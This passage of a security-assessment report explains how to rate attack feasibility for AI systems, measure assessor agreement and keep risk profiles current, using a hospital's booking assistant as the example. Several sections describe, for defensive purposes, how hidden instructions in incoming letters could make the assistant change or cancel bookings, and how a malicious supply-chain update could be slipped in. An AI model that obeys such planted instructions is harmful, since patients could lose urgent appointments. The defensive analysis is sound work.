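Suppose a mitigation has two mandatory controls with scores of 2 and 1, and two compensating controls with scores of 0 and 3. Its strength is min(1, 3) = 1, so the compensating control that scored 3 can't make up for the mandatory control that scored 1.

Third, rules turn these strengths into a feasibility level for each attack technique. Feasibility means how achievable the technique is for an attacker who already has the relevant access, such as the ability to send requests, not how often anyone will try it. Each technique has core mitigations, which block the attack, and optional ones, which add another layer of defence. The first table row that fits determines the level.

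| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has a strength of 0 |
| 2 | At least one core mitigation has a strength of 1, or an optional one has 0 |
| 1 | At least one core mitigation has a strength of 2, or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has a strength of 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

Finally, the system's owner gives each technique an impact level, from 0 for negligible harm to 3 for severe harm such as a long outage or a large-scale loss of integrity. Each technique then has two numbers, feasibility and impact, and a reader can trace the feasibility back through the rules to the files the assessor examined.

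### The test on five projects

Huang and colleagues applied the method to five open-source projects. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe are systems for running models, Ultralytics is a computer-vision package, and Cassava Example is a demonstration that classifies photographs of cassava leaves. The researchers used only files in the projects' public repositories, which limited them to 15 of the 62 controls and 54 ATLAS techniques. They set every impact level to 2 because they didn't know where people would use the software.

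They then calculated what would happen if each project had the strongest score on up to eight of the 15 controls, including a software bill of materials, vulnerability scanning and an incident plan. They summarised each project by multiplying feasibility by impact for each technique and adding up the products.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after |
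|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

Cassava Example started at the highest possible index, 324 (54 × 3 × 2). Its index fell by 58 points, but 43 of its 54 techniques stayed at the top level. KServe's index fell by 14 points, entirely because the seven techniques that needed attention least moved from level 1 to level 0. General good security practice doesn't help much against an attack whose core defence is missing, and the worst product for a single technique was 6 in every project, both before and after.

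These changes were hypothetical, so Huang and colleagues also made two real ones. They copied KServe and vLLM, added automatic bills of materials and code scanning, and scored the copies again. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0. For KServe, that would lower the index from 198 to 196.

They also used software to search for inputs that would break the rules, and found none in 302 checks. The checks show, for example, that every possible set of scores produces a level and that a stronger control never raises feasibility. Checking this with software is useful because a rule that raised feasibility for a stronger control would be hard to notice in a long table. But the checks test only the logic of the rules, and would pass even if the rules had nothing to do with how attacks work.

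### What people still decide

The word "deterministic" in the paper's title applies once the scores and rules are fixed. People make several choices before that, and some greatly affect the result.

An assessor still scores the controls. When a second assessor scored two of the projects, the two assessors agreed on 18 of 30 scores and differed by more than one level only once. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the result, but they don't report feasibility levels calculated from the second set of scores. In seven of the twelve disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. The rules are most sensitive to this difference, because a single 0 in a core mitigation puts a technique at the top level.

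Someone must also decide which controls a mitigation needs and whether one control can replace another. Huang and colleagues tested two alternatives to their own rules. When they made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements, so the scores could no longer distinguish careful projects from careless ones. When they let any control replace any other, KServe's index fell from 192 to 172, a larger improvement than under the original rules. Deciding which mitigations are core and which are optional also takes judgement, as does setting the impact level.

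A control with no evidence counts as missing and scores 0. This cautious rule stops projects from getting credit for promises. However, an organisation with a well-rehearsed but private incident plan gets the same 0 as one with no plan. The hospital can avoid this problem because it can inspect its own files.

A hurried user can misread the scales. A higher score normally means a stronger control, but the scale for untrusted input runs from 0 for "closed" to 3 for "fully open". Huang and colleagues marked this scale with a symbol and left it out of their test. An assessor who treated it like the others would give the hospital's public inbox the score for the strongest control.

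A more basic limit is that nobody attacked the projects. The study shows that the levels change when the controls change, as the rules require, but not that a technique at level 3 succeeds more often than one at level 1. Researchers could test this by giving the same attackers a fixed amount of time against systems with different levels. Until then, a feasibility level is best read as describing which defences are missing.

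### Adding and multiplying ordered levels

The levels from 0 to 3 are ordinal, so level 3 is worse than level 2, but the distance between them is undefined. Adding levels treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 0 to 1, which the definitions don't support. In the index, three techniques that each rise from 0 to 1 cancel out one that falls from 3 to 0, although no one has shown that these changes matter equally.

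Data from the five projects show how much this can distort a comparison. Before the improvements, TorchServe had 30 techniques at level 3, 20 at level 2 and 4 at level 1. After them, Ultralytics had 38 at level 3, 7 at level 2 and 9 at level 0. With an impact of 2 throughout:

TorchServe before: 2 × (30 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 268

Ultralytics after: 2 × (38 × 3 + 7 × 2) = 256

Ultralytics seems to be in the better position. Now call the top level 4 instead of 3, which leaves the order of the levels unchanged:

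TorchServe before: 2 × (30 × 4 + 20 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 328

Ultralytics after: 2 × (38 × 4 + 7 × 2) = 332

TorchServe now seems to be in the better position. The ranking came from the choice of numbers and not from the evidence.

Multiplication can also hide a difference in severity, as it did with FMEA's risk priority numbers. At the hospital, the disclosure of a diagnosis (feasibility 3, impact 2) and a stolen password that lets someone cancel cancer appointments (feasibility 2, impact 3) would both score 6.

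This objection applies to the summary index by Huang and colleagues. They largely accept it, calling the index a heuristic and relying mainly on the number of techniques at each level. Stronger controls can't raise any technique's feasibility, so within one project they can't raise the index, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as the numbers keep the levels in order. But the size of a change and the ranking of different projects can depend on the numbers chosen.

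The objection mostly doesn't apply to the feasibility levels, because the rules only compare the lowest or highest score with a threshold. The rules do assume that a 2 for one control is roughly equivalent to a 2 for another. It is debatable whether an automatically generated bill of materials is equivalent to role-based access rights, but the assumption is at least visible in the scoring guide.

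### Severity scores and money

Security teams already widely use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker can reach it, what access they need, whether a user has to do something, and what the attacker can damage. Version 4, released in 2023, avoids part of the problem with ordinal numbers. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups by severity, and assigned scores along the resulting order, though a flaw that scores 8 still isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4.

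CVSS suits the ordinary software around the assistant, whose suppliers publish scores for known flaws. It works less well for the assistant itself, which has no CVE entry to score. The hospital could answer the CVSS questions itself, and the answers for a hidden instruction would be alarming, because an attacker can reach the system by e-mail without an account or a clerk's help. But the score would measure only severity, not how likely an attack was or which of the hospital's controls was missing.

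OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is meant to cover what CVSS leaves out. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, the assessor gives an agent 0, half a point or a full point for each of ten traits, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. The assessor then averages the total with the CVSS score and adjusts the result for the state of the threat. The ten traits are a good checklist, and several match facts in the hospital's type block, but the average is harder to defend. A flaw of severity 9 in an agent with a total of 3 scores 6 before the adjustment, as does a flaw of severity 3 in an agent with a total of 9. The same score can therefore describe a flaw that may need repair tonight and one that may call for a decision about whether the agent should have so much freedom.

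Estimating losses in money removes the problem with arithmetic, because a loss of €200,000 is twice as large as a loss of €100,000. A common method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), combines how often a loss occurs with how large it is. Suppose a mass cancellation of bookings would cost the hospital €400,000 in overtime, extra clinics and compensation. If it happened once in ten years, the expected loss would be €40,000 a year.

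The frequency of attacks is hard to estimate because nobody has good figures for booking assistants. An honest estimate might run from once in three years to once in thirty, which puts the expected loss between about €13,000 and €133,000 a year. If having a clerk approve every booking cost €50,000 a year, it would be worth the money near the top of that range but not near the bottom. The calculation also leaves out the harm to a patient whose cancer treatment starts too late, unless the hospital is willing to put a monetary value on it. Monetary estimates are useful for comparing expensive controls once there is some history of incidents, but they are a poor basis for the first rating of a new type of system.

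### Rating the referral assistant

The hospital can use the Southampton rules without the index, but it then has to choose the core and optional mitigations for each technique itself. It keeps these simple. For changes to bookings, the core mitigation has two mandatory controls, access to important systems and restrictions on risky functions. The first scores 1 because the office has only a basic shared login, and the second scores 0 because the assistant can cancel bookings without approval. The strength is min(1, 0) = 0, so the feasibility is 3.

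The impact levels follow from the deployment block. An attack on integrity gets 3, because a wrong booking could cost a life, and attacks on confidentiality or availability get 2. Because the products would mislead, the hospital writes down in advance what each pair means:

- Impact 3 with feasibility 2 or 3: fix before the assistant handles any more referrals.
- Impact 2 with feasibility 3: fix within three months.
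- Anything lower: record it and review it once a year.

| Failure mode | Core control scores now | Optional control score now | Feasibility | Impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's instruction changes bookings (AML.T0101) | Access 1; restrictions on risky functions 0 | Monitoring 0 | 3 | 3 | Fix first |
| An attacker logs in as the booking office (AML.T0012) | Access 1 | Audit trail 1 | 2 | 3 | Fix first |
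| A booking note discloses a patient's record (AML.T0086) | Output filter 0 | Monitoring 0 | 3 | 2 | Three months |
| A flood of e-mails stops the assistant (AML.T0029) | Rate limit 0 | Monitoring 0 | 3 | 2 | Three months |

The hospital stops the assistant for a week. It gives every clerk a personal account with a two-step login, limits the assistant's account to creating bookings, and sends all other changes to a clerk. Access and restrictions on risky functions now both score 2. The stolen-login row falls to feasibility 1, but the row for changed bookings falls only to 2 because monitoring, an optional mitigation, still has a strength of 0. The hospital can resume using the assistant once someone starts checking its bookings occasionally, which raises monitoring to 1 and lowers that row to feasibility 1.

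The scoring guide handles the disclosure row poorly. The hospital replaces free-text notes with a fixed list, such as "interpreter needed", so the assistant can no longer copy a diagnosis into a letter. But the guide gives points for filters that use keywords, rules or models, and a fixed list is not a filter, so a literal reading leaves the score at 0 and the feasibility at 3. The assessor should mark the technique as no longer applicable and give the reason, rather than buy a filter to improve the score. In the last row, a fixed limit on incoming e-mails scores 1, which lowers the feasibility to 2.

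Six of the hospital's fourteen failure modes have no ATLAS technique, so the method can't rate them. One of these is the assistant's misreading of genuine letters, which the hospital can measure directly. If clerks compare 200 past referrals with the bookings and find two in the wrong clinic, the measured error rate is 1 per cent, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. At 60 referrals a day, 1 per cent means about three patients in the wrong clinic every working week, even without an attacker. The hospital therefore has a clerk check every urgent booking against the original letter, even though none of its four rated attacks still requires urgent action.

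## Whether assessors reach the same classification

The hospital based its controls and ratings on two assessors' answers in the profile. Another pair might have answered differently and left the hospital with different controls for the same assistant. Researchers have found that people who classify AI systems, rate software flaws or label attacks agree well on some questions and hardly better than chance on others.

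### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two assessors give the same label. Accuracy is the share of an assessor's labels that match a reference answer, usually from experts. Two assessors can agree on every item and still be inaccurate if they misread a definition in the same way.

People also agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

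kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as luck would produce. Suppose two assessors each sort 100 systems into "generative" and "other". Each calls 90 of them generative, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If both had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "generative" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the systems and "other" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

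kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The counts show why kappa is so low.

| | Second assessor: generative | Second assessor: other |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: generative | 82 | 8 |
| First assessor: other | 8 | 2 |

Each assessor classified ten systems as non-generative, but only two systems are on both lists. A hospital that wanted to find its non-generative systems couldn't rely on either list.

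A given rate of agreement is stronger evidence of consistent classification when the labels are evenly spread, because less agreement is then expected by chance. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model sorted 138 uses of AI in mobile and wearable devices into risk classes under the EU's AI Act and agreed with two of the researchers in 85 per cent of cases. About 58 per cent of the uses were high-risk and 41 per cent low-risk. If the model and the researchers used the labels in these proportions, they would have agreed by chance in about 51 per cent of cases, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.70.

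Many researchers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" by convention. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it is best read alongside the counts. Some studies use Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing answers. Both have roughly the same scale.

The more facets a form has, the less likely two assessors are to produce identical profiles. If they agree on each of nine independent facets 90 per cent of the time, 39 per cent of their profiles will be identical (0.9⁹). At 80 per cent agreement, this falls to 13 per cent (0.8⁹), and the assessors differ on 1.8 facets on average. Since whole profiles will usually differ, it is more useful to find out which questions cause the disagreement.

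### The CSET experiment

The most thorough test with AI systems seems to be one that CSET ran in 2020 and Aiken published in 2021. She recruited 361 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read short descriptions of systems, such as a credit-scoring program or software that detects icebergs in satellite images, and made 1,831 classifications.

Each person used one of four frameworks. Three had only two dimensions, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in their labels for autonomy. Framework A used high, medium, low and none; Framework B used significant, some and minimal; and Framework C used action, decision and perception. Framework D, the early OECD version, had nine dimensions.

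Aiken called a dimension of a system consistent if at least 65 per cent of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65 per cent chose the experts' level. With Framework C, 44 per cent of dimensions were both consistent and accurate. Impact met both criteria for five of the eight systems, but autonomy did so for only two. With Framework D, 51 per cent of dimensions were consistent and 48 per cent were accurate. The difference between these figures comes from a program that predicts how drugs interact. For example, 76 per cent of respondents rated its autonomy as medium, but the experts had rated it as low.

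Framework D looks slightly better than C, but seven of D's nine dimensions appear in no other framework. On autonomy and impact alone, consistency was 43 per cent for D and 44 per cent for C. Aiken calls comparisons between the frameworks only suggestive.

Respondents did best on a system's context, such as its industry and its users. They struggled with technical facts, and for three systems their answers about the structure of the data were no better than random. Autonomy was the hardest to classify, and respondents using Framework D didn't reach a consistent, accurate answer about it for any system. Aiken gave only some of the respondents using Framework A a rubric, a table summarising the levels, and those without it were significantly less accurate.

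The 65 per cent threshold allows substantial disagreement. If 65 per cent of respondents choose one level and 35 per cent another, two respondents picked at random agree in only 0.65² + 0.35² = 55 per cent of cases. Aiken also calculated agreement between pairs directly, and it ranged from 94 per cent on the impact of a missile-defence system to 28 per cent on the autonomy of two systems under Framework A. Choosing among that framework's four levels at random would produce 25 per cent agreement.

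The online respondents were not security assessors, and only 13 per cent said they were highly familiar with AI. Eleven US officials who took the survey were accurate on 58 per cent of dimensions, compared with 52 per cent for the online respondents. Both groups had more trouble with autonomy than with impact. Eleven people are too few to settle whether expertise helps. The experts who supplied the reference answers also disagreed at times.

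Respondents had only a short description, whereas the hospital's assessors can open the assistant's settings and question the clerks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which questions are hard than of how often the hospital's assessors would agree.

### Later tests with practitioners

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with security assessors. In the closest later study, *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large company an online decision tree for finding a system's risk level under the AI Act. The study can't measure agreement because the participants classified systems from their own work, but it shows where they got stuck. Of the 67 people in the main phase, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU laws require an outside body to check the product.

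In an earlier phase, Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 people use the tool. The question about prohibited practices concerned a system's intended use, but several participants thought about how somebody might misuse theirs, which often led to the wrong class. These participants were answering a different question from the others, but an agreement study would have recorded a dispute about risk.

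In *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts judged the riskiness of AI uses and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.49, possibly because they considered different things. For example, two experts rated a robot's detection of obstacles and people as high-risk because a malfunction could hurt somebody. The third argued for a lower class because the use was necessary, which is an argument about benefit.

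*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that its decision tree made people without legal training faster and more accurate. The evidence is limited, however. A thesis from the same university, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, tested its tree on 16 people.

Legal text can be hard to classify even for people who study it. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters classified 87 requirements from the AI Act, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69. They agreed least on which requirements concerned AI-specific risks, the study's subject.

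### Severity scores

Security specialists have used CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, for much longer than anyone has classified AI agents, so they might agree more on its scores. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four common flaws each using CVSS version 3.1.

One question, called Scope, is whether an attack can affect anything beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. For every flaw on which the researchers tested this question, about 60 per cent of participants answered no and 40 per cent answered yes. At that split, two participants picked at random would agree 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they answered by tossing a coin. Version 4 replaced Scope with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems.

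Assessors also disagree about whether an attack requires a user to do something. For an attack in which the victim has to click a link the attacker has prepared, 76 per cent of participants said that user interaction was required. In a related type, the malicious code sits on a web page and runs when the victim visits it. Participants understood this attack but disagreed about whether the visit counted as user interaction. Only 58 per cent said it did, although the official examples count it.

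Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave at least one flaw a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. The participants had not become stricter or more lenient overall, as 27 ratings went up and 24 went down. Because the same person can rate the same flaw differently at different times, some of the disagreement between colleagues would remain even if they shared the same views.

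Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called troublesome, so CVSS is probably more consistent on average than these figures suggest. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but participants who consulted the documentation while rating did better. About 30 per cent of participants had never read it. One admitted picking an answer because it produced the low score they thought the flaw deserved.

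### Labelling attacks with ATT&CK

If the hospital were attacked, an analyst might read the incident report and label each step with an ATT&CK technique. She would first have to notice which sentences describe a technique, then choose the right one from more than 200.

Two analysts often come away with different lists. *AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the sets of techniques that two annotators found in the same reports, using a measure called F1:

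F1 = 2 × shared labels ÷ (labels on the first list + labels on the second list)

In one report from *CTI-HAL* (2025), one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19. They had 11 in common and gave eight of these the same label. *CTI-HAL* gives an average alpha of 0.65 for this report and calls it substantial, but the statistic seems to cover only the 11 common annotations. F1, which also counts the annotations that only one person made, is 2 × 8 ÷ (22 + 19), or 39 per cent. The average across a sample of nine reports was 54 per cent.

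Average agreement can also hide differences between techniques. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but only 65 of them reached 0.7. A hospital that mainly worries about stolen passwords would need the kappa for the technique that involves them.

Some studies give assessors an easier task. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked existing labels and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. (Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.) This result isn't equivalent to a similar kappa from people who assigned labels from scratch, because a checker doesn't have to choose the right technique from hundreds.

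### Language models as classifiers

A hospital could use a language model to fill in the labels. This would be cheaper, and using one model for every system might remove differences between assessors. But recent tests suggest that models have trouble with many of the same questions that people do.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They used three language models to sort 6,639 reported incidents into 20 classes of risk, then checked samples by hand. Precision, the share of incidents placed in a class that belonged there, varied widely.

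| Class | Precision | What the models confused it with |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 93% | Little |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 31% | Prompt injection, because attackers often do both |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 13% | Poisoned data or models |

A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the classes, and human reviewers also found such cases hard to resolve. The definitions overlap, so a better model wouldn't solve this problem. When Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, they reproduced only 26 per cent of the labels.

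They also tested four models against incidents that a person had labelled. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, ranged from 0.69 to 0.74. The baseline classifier scored higher, at 0.86, but it never answered "out of scope", although about 38 per cent of the incidents were out of scope. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

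In *From Description to Score* (2025), six models answered the CVSS questions from written descriptions of flaws. They were most accurate on how an attacker reaches the flaw and whether a user must act. When asked how difficult the attack is, a model that always answered "low" would have been right for 83 per cent of the flaws, and GPT-5, the best model, improved on that baseline by less than one percentage point. An accuracy above 80 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of skill on that question. The same problem applies to the two assessors who agreed on 84 systems out of 100.

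Models can classify reasonably well when the categories are clear. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 AI incidents and found that they matched human labels for 87 per cent of the remedies that followed and 79 per cent of the people or organisations involved. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), models did better on the risk classes that the Act spells out than on the others.

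In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models judged 1,200 answers to patients. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer stated a dose (alpha 0.70), but much less on whether it was overconfident (0.31) or involved a high-alert medication (0.19). A dose is often clear from the wording, while the other two questions take clinical judgement.

Agreement between model-generated answers is also weaker evidence that a classification is correct than agreement between people working independently. If both of the hospital's assessors paste the supplier's brochure into the same model, they will probably get the same answers, including the same mistakes. At least one of them should examine the system itself and record their answers before looking at the model's suggestion.

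### What raises agreement

The best-supported improvement is to show people the definitions while they work. The strongest evidence comes from Aiken, who randomly assigned people to work with or without her rubric. The CVSS study also supports this, although people who look things up may also be more careful in general. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, participants opened definitions and examples more than any other help.

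Some evidence also suggests that assessors agree more often when labels describe something they can observe. Framework C's autonomy labels did this, but its definitions were also shorter than Framework A's, so the labels may not be the only reason for the higher agreement. The medical test, which used different raters, supports the same idea.

Written rules for disputed cases probably help too. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators who had practised on examples and had a guideline on the most common disputes reached a kappa of 0.76 for ATT&CK labels before anyone had settled the disagreements. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer agreed on all 20 incidents, partly because both labelled unclear cases by their consequences. But even if they generally agreed only 86 per cent of the time, they would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty.

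Practice rounds can produce even higher figures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports kappas from 0.89 to 0.93, but the researchers labelled in several rounds and adopted the best result. People who have argued over the same cases for weeks share habits that a new colleague lacks, so an organisation should test its form on somebody who missed those discussions. Fixed scoring rules, like those from Southampton, can't replace this practice and testing, because assessors still have to agree on the scores that go into them.

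The hospital could run its own small test by having its two assessors separately complete the form for 20 systems. If they agree on a question for 16 of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. A test this small can't establish that the form is reliable, but it will identify the worst questions. For example, one assessor might say that the referral assistant has no memory because its memory setting is off, while the other says it has memory because it reads its own booking notes. The hospital can then add a rule that any text a system writes and later reads counts as memory.

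### When different labels lead to the same controls

Two assessors sometimes choose different labels but recommend the same safeguards, as with the referral assistant. In such cases, the hospital is equally safe whichever label is used.

| Question | First assessor | Second assessor | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Hospital care | Health sector | None |
| How a hidden instruction in a filed letter got in | Through a public mailbox (AML.T0093) | Through a data source (AML.T0099) | Both would limit the assistant's powers, but only the second would check letters already on file |
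| Harm from a loss of integrity | Moderate | High | A different baseline |
| Autonomy | Level 4 | Level 4 | Possibly large, because level 4 covers assistants with and without approval of every booking |

The last row is awkward for anyone who relies on agreement statistics, because the two assessors agree perfectly and may still want different controls.

Whether a disagreement matters also depends on the hospital's thresholds for action. Under its rule, the hospital must address an attack with impact 3 and feasibility 2 or 3 before the assistant handles more referrals. If two assessors rate the feasibility of an impact 3 attack as 2 and 3, they would take the same action, but if they rate it as 1 and 2, one would keep the assistant running and the other would stop it. Weighted kappa can reflect this if the hospital gives no penalty to disagreements that don't change the action.

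The reply is weaker for CVSS, because 59 per cent of participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues said they used it to decide which flaws to deal with first. Rating a flaw high instead of medium can mean it is dealt with sooner, even if the repair is the same.

*Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tests the link to controls more directly. It derives one set of controls from the ATT&CK techniques that people found in attack reports and a second set from the techniques that software predicted, then checks which controls the second set lacks. The comparison relies on a table that links techniques to controls. Two of the researchers disagreed 26 times while extending that table, and a third decided those cases. Assessors with identical labels could therefore still choose different controls.

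The hospital should first compare the two assessors' lists of controls and trace any difference to the answers that caused it. It can leave harmless differences unresolved if it uses the profile only to protect this one assistant. A regulator who pools profiles from hundreds of hospitals has to be stricter about differences, because she will search and count by label and may never see the controls.

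## Keeping profiles current

After a year of use, some entries in the referral assistant's profile will probably be out of date, however carefully the two assessors filled them in. The supplier may have replaced the model. Researchers may have found an attack that nobody had described when the assessors read the catalogues. A catalogue's editors may have split or renumbered an entry, so a label that was right last year now means something else.

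How an assessor updates a profile depends on why it is out of date. If the assistant has changed, somebody has to examine it again. If a new attack has been discovered, the assessor can usually start from the profile, which already records whether outsiders can reach the model and what its tools can do. If only a label has changed, she has to match the old label to the new one, and the hospital's safeguards can stay as they are. An assessor who confuses these causes may spend a week re-examining an assistant because MITRE has renumbered a list, or may update only a number when the assistant has also gained a new tool.

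### Changes to the system

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Misread letters; response to hidden instructions |
| New tool or function | The mail tool can send as well as read | Routes by which patient data can leave |
| New data source | The assistant reads a regional archive of scans | Who can write to the archive |
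| New permission | The assistant's account can cancel bookings again | The most harmful action; the feasibility of attacks |
| New user group | Patients may write to the referral inbox themselves | Untrusted inputs; volume of e-mail |
| Change around the system | Two clerks leave and the hospital doesn't replace them | How long the hospital can manage without the assistant |

The last trigger is easy to miss because nobody has touched the software.

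An organisation that practises configuration control keeps an approved description of each system and reviews every departure from it. NIST's January outline for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes baseline configuration (CM-02) and impact analysis (CM-04) among its worked examples, and proposes adding change control (CM-03) and separate test environments (CM-04(01)). At the hospital, the components block can serve as the baseline. If a manager wanted to let the assistant cancel bookings again, an assessor would work out which failure modes the change affects, and the IT department would test it on a copy of the appointment book before anyone approved it.

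Some changes bypass this procedure. For instance, an update to the appointment-book software might let every account that can create bookings cancel them too. Continuous monitoring (CA-07), also on NIST's list, is meant to catch such cases. A short program could compare the assistant's actual permissions with the profile every night and report any difference. This works only if the profile lists permissions one by one, because software can't compare a setting with a phrase like "limited access".

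### Which changes count in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the system's provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

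The legal triggers for reassessment differ from the security ones. The referral assistant is probably not legally high-risk, so the hospital could let it send e-mail without a new conformity assessment, even though this would be one of the most dangerous changes the hospital could make. Letting the assistant turn down referrals might require almost no change to the software, but if that use made the system high-risk, the hospital would legally become its provider.

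The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI get some changes authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company that sells software for spotting melanomas in photographs could plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more melanomas than the old one. The plan couldn't cover a new use, such as diagnosing eczema.

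The hospital can use this idea even though the assistant is probably not a medical device. Its plan might let the IT department add a clinic to the assistant's list after a fixed set of tests, but require a reassessment for any new tool. That way, people debate which changes are routine before a change becomes urgent.

### When the supplier changes the model

The hospital can't update a profile for a change it doesn't know about, and the supplier can replace its hosted model without telling anyone. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change before retiring them. The referral assistant's supplier doesn't publish exact versions, so the hospital should ask for a contract that requires notice of model changes, and should also run its own tests on the model.

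Suppose the hospital takes 100 past referrals each week, removes the names, and has the assistant book them in a test copy of the appointment book. The clerks already know the right clinic for each. If the assistant normally gets 1 per cent wrong, it will make four or more mistakes in only about 2 per cent of these tests, so an alarm set at four would go off falsely about once a year. If a new model gets 5 per cent wrong, the alarm will go off in about 74 per cent of tests. The chance of missing the change two weeks in a row is about 7 per cent (0.26²).

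This test measures accuracy on ordinary letters, but a new model might read those as well as the old one and still be easier to trick. The hospital should therefore add some letters with a harmless hidden instruction, such as one that asks for the wrong clinic, though even these are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Attackers can also exploit customers' trust in updates. In the ATLAS technique AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits until people use it, and then releases a malicious update. MITRE notes that organisations often examine a component most closely when they first consider it. Many updates repair flaws, so refusing them all isn't a good answer. For the tools it runs itself, the hospital can install each update on the test system first and compare the tool's permissions and descriptions with those of the previous version.

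### New attacks and the pace of ATLAS

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. An archived MITRE list shows updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. It has also replaced version numbers such as 5.0.0 with dates, so the July 2026 file is version 2026.07.

The catalogue grew by 59 per cent in ten months, from 112 records (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques) in version 5.0.0, from September 2025, to 178 in the July 2026 file. A profile from September 2025 could therefore lack several relevant attacks even if nothing at the hospital had changed.

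The file's header gives 27 May 2026 as the date of the last change, but some records date from 31 July, so a program that checked only the header would miss them. Many records also have 27 May as their last change, which suggests a mass edit, and the date doesn't show whether MITRE corrected a comma or changed a definition. The hospital therefore has to compare the text of the records it uses.

MITRE has begun to write rapid response reports on incidents that can't wait for the next release. Cunningham and Dotter describe them as a quicker way to investigate new incidents and advise defenders. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) is a similar study by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the research centre at MITRE that supports work on ATLAS. The hospital should act on such a report if it describes an attack route that exists in the assistant, but can wait to update the profile's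 technique numbers until MITRE has settled them in ATLAS.

Keeping profiles current takes little work in most months. The catalogue grew by about six or seven records a month, and an assessor can dismiss most of them by checking the facts in the profile. If a new technique only works against agents that browse the web, an organisation with 100 profiles can search them for those agents.

### Gaps in the US vulnerability database

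Many organisations rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, for information about flaws in ordinary software. The NVD enriches the numbered flaws from CVE by adding information such as a severity score, the type of weakness, and a machine-readable list of affected products. Scanning software uses that list to match flaws to the programs an organisation has installed.

NIST sharply reduced its enrichment of reported flaws in February 2024, and a large backlog built up as the number of reports kept rising. In April 2026 it stopped trying to enrich every flaw and began giving priority to those that attackers are known to exploit, those in software the US government uses, and those in software NIST classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. Users can ask it to reconsider a particular flaw. NIST also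 moved the older backlog into the unscheduled category.

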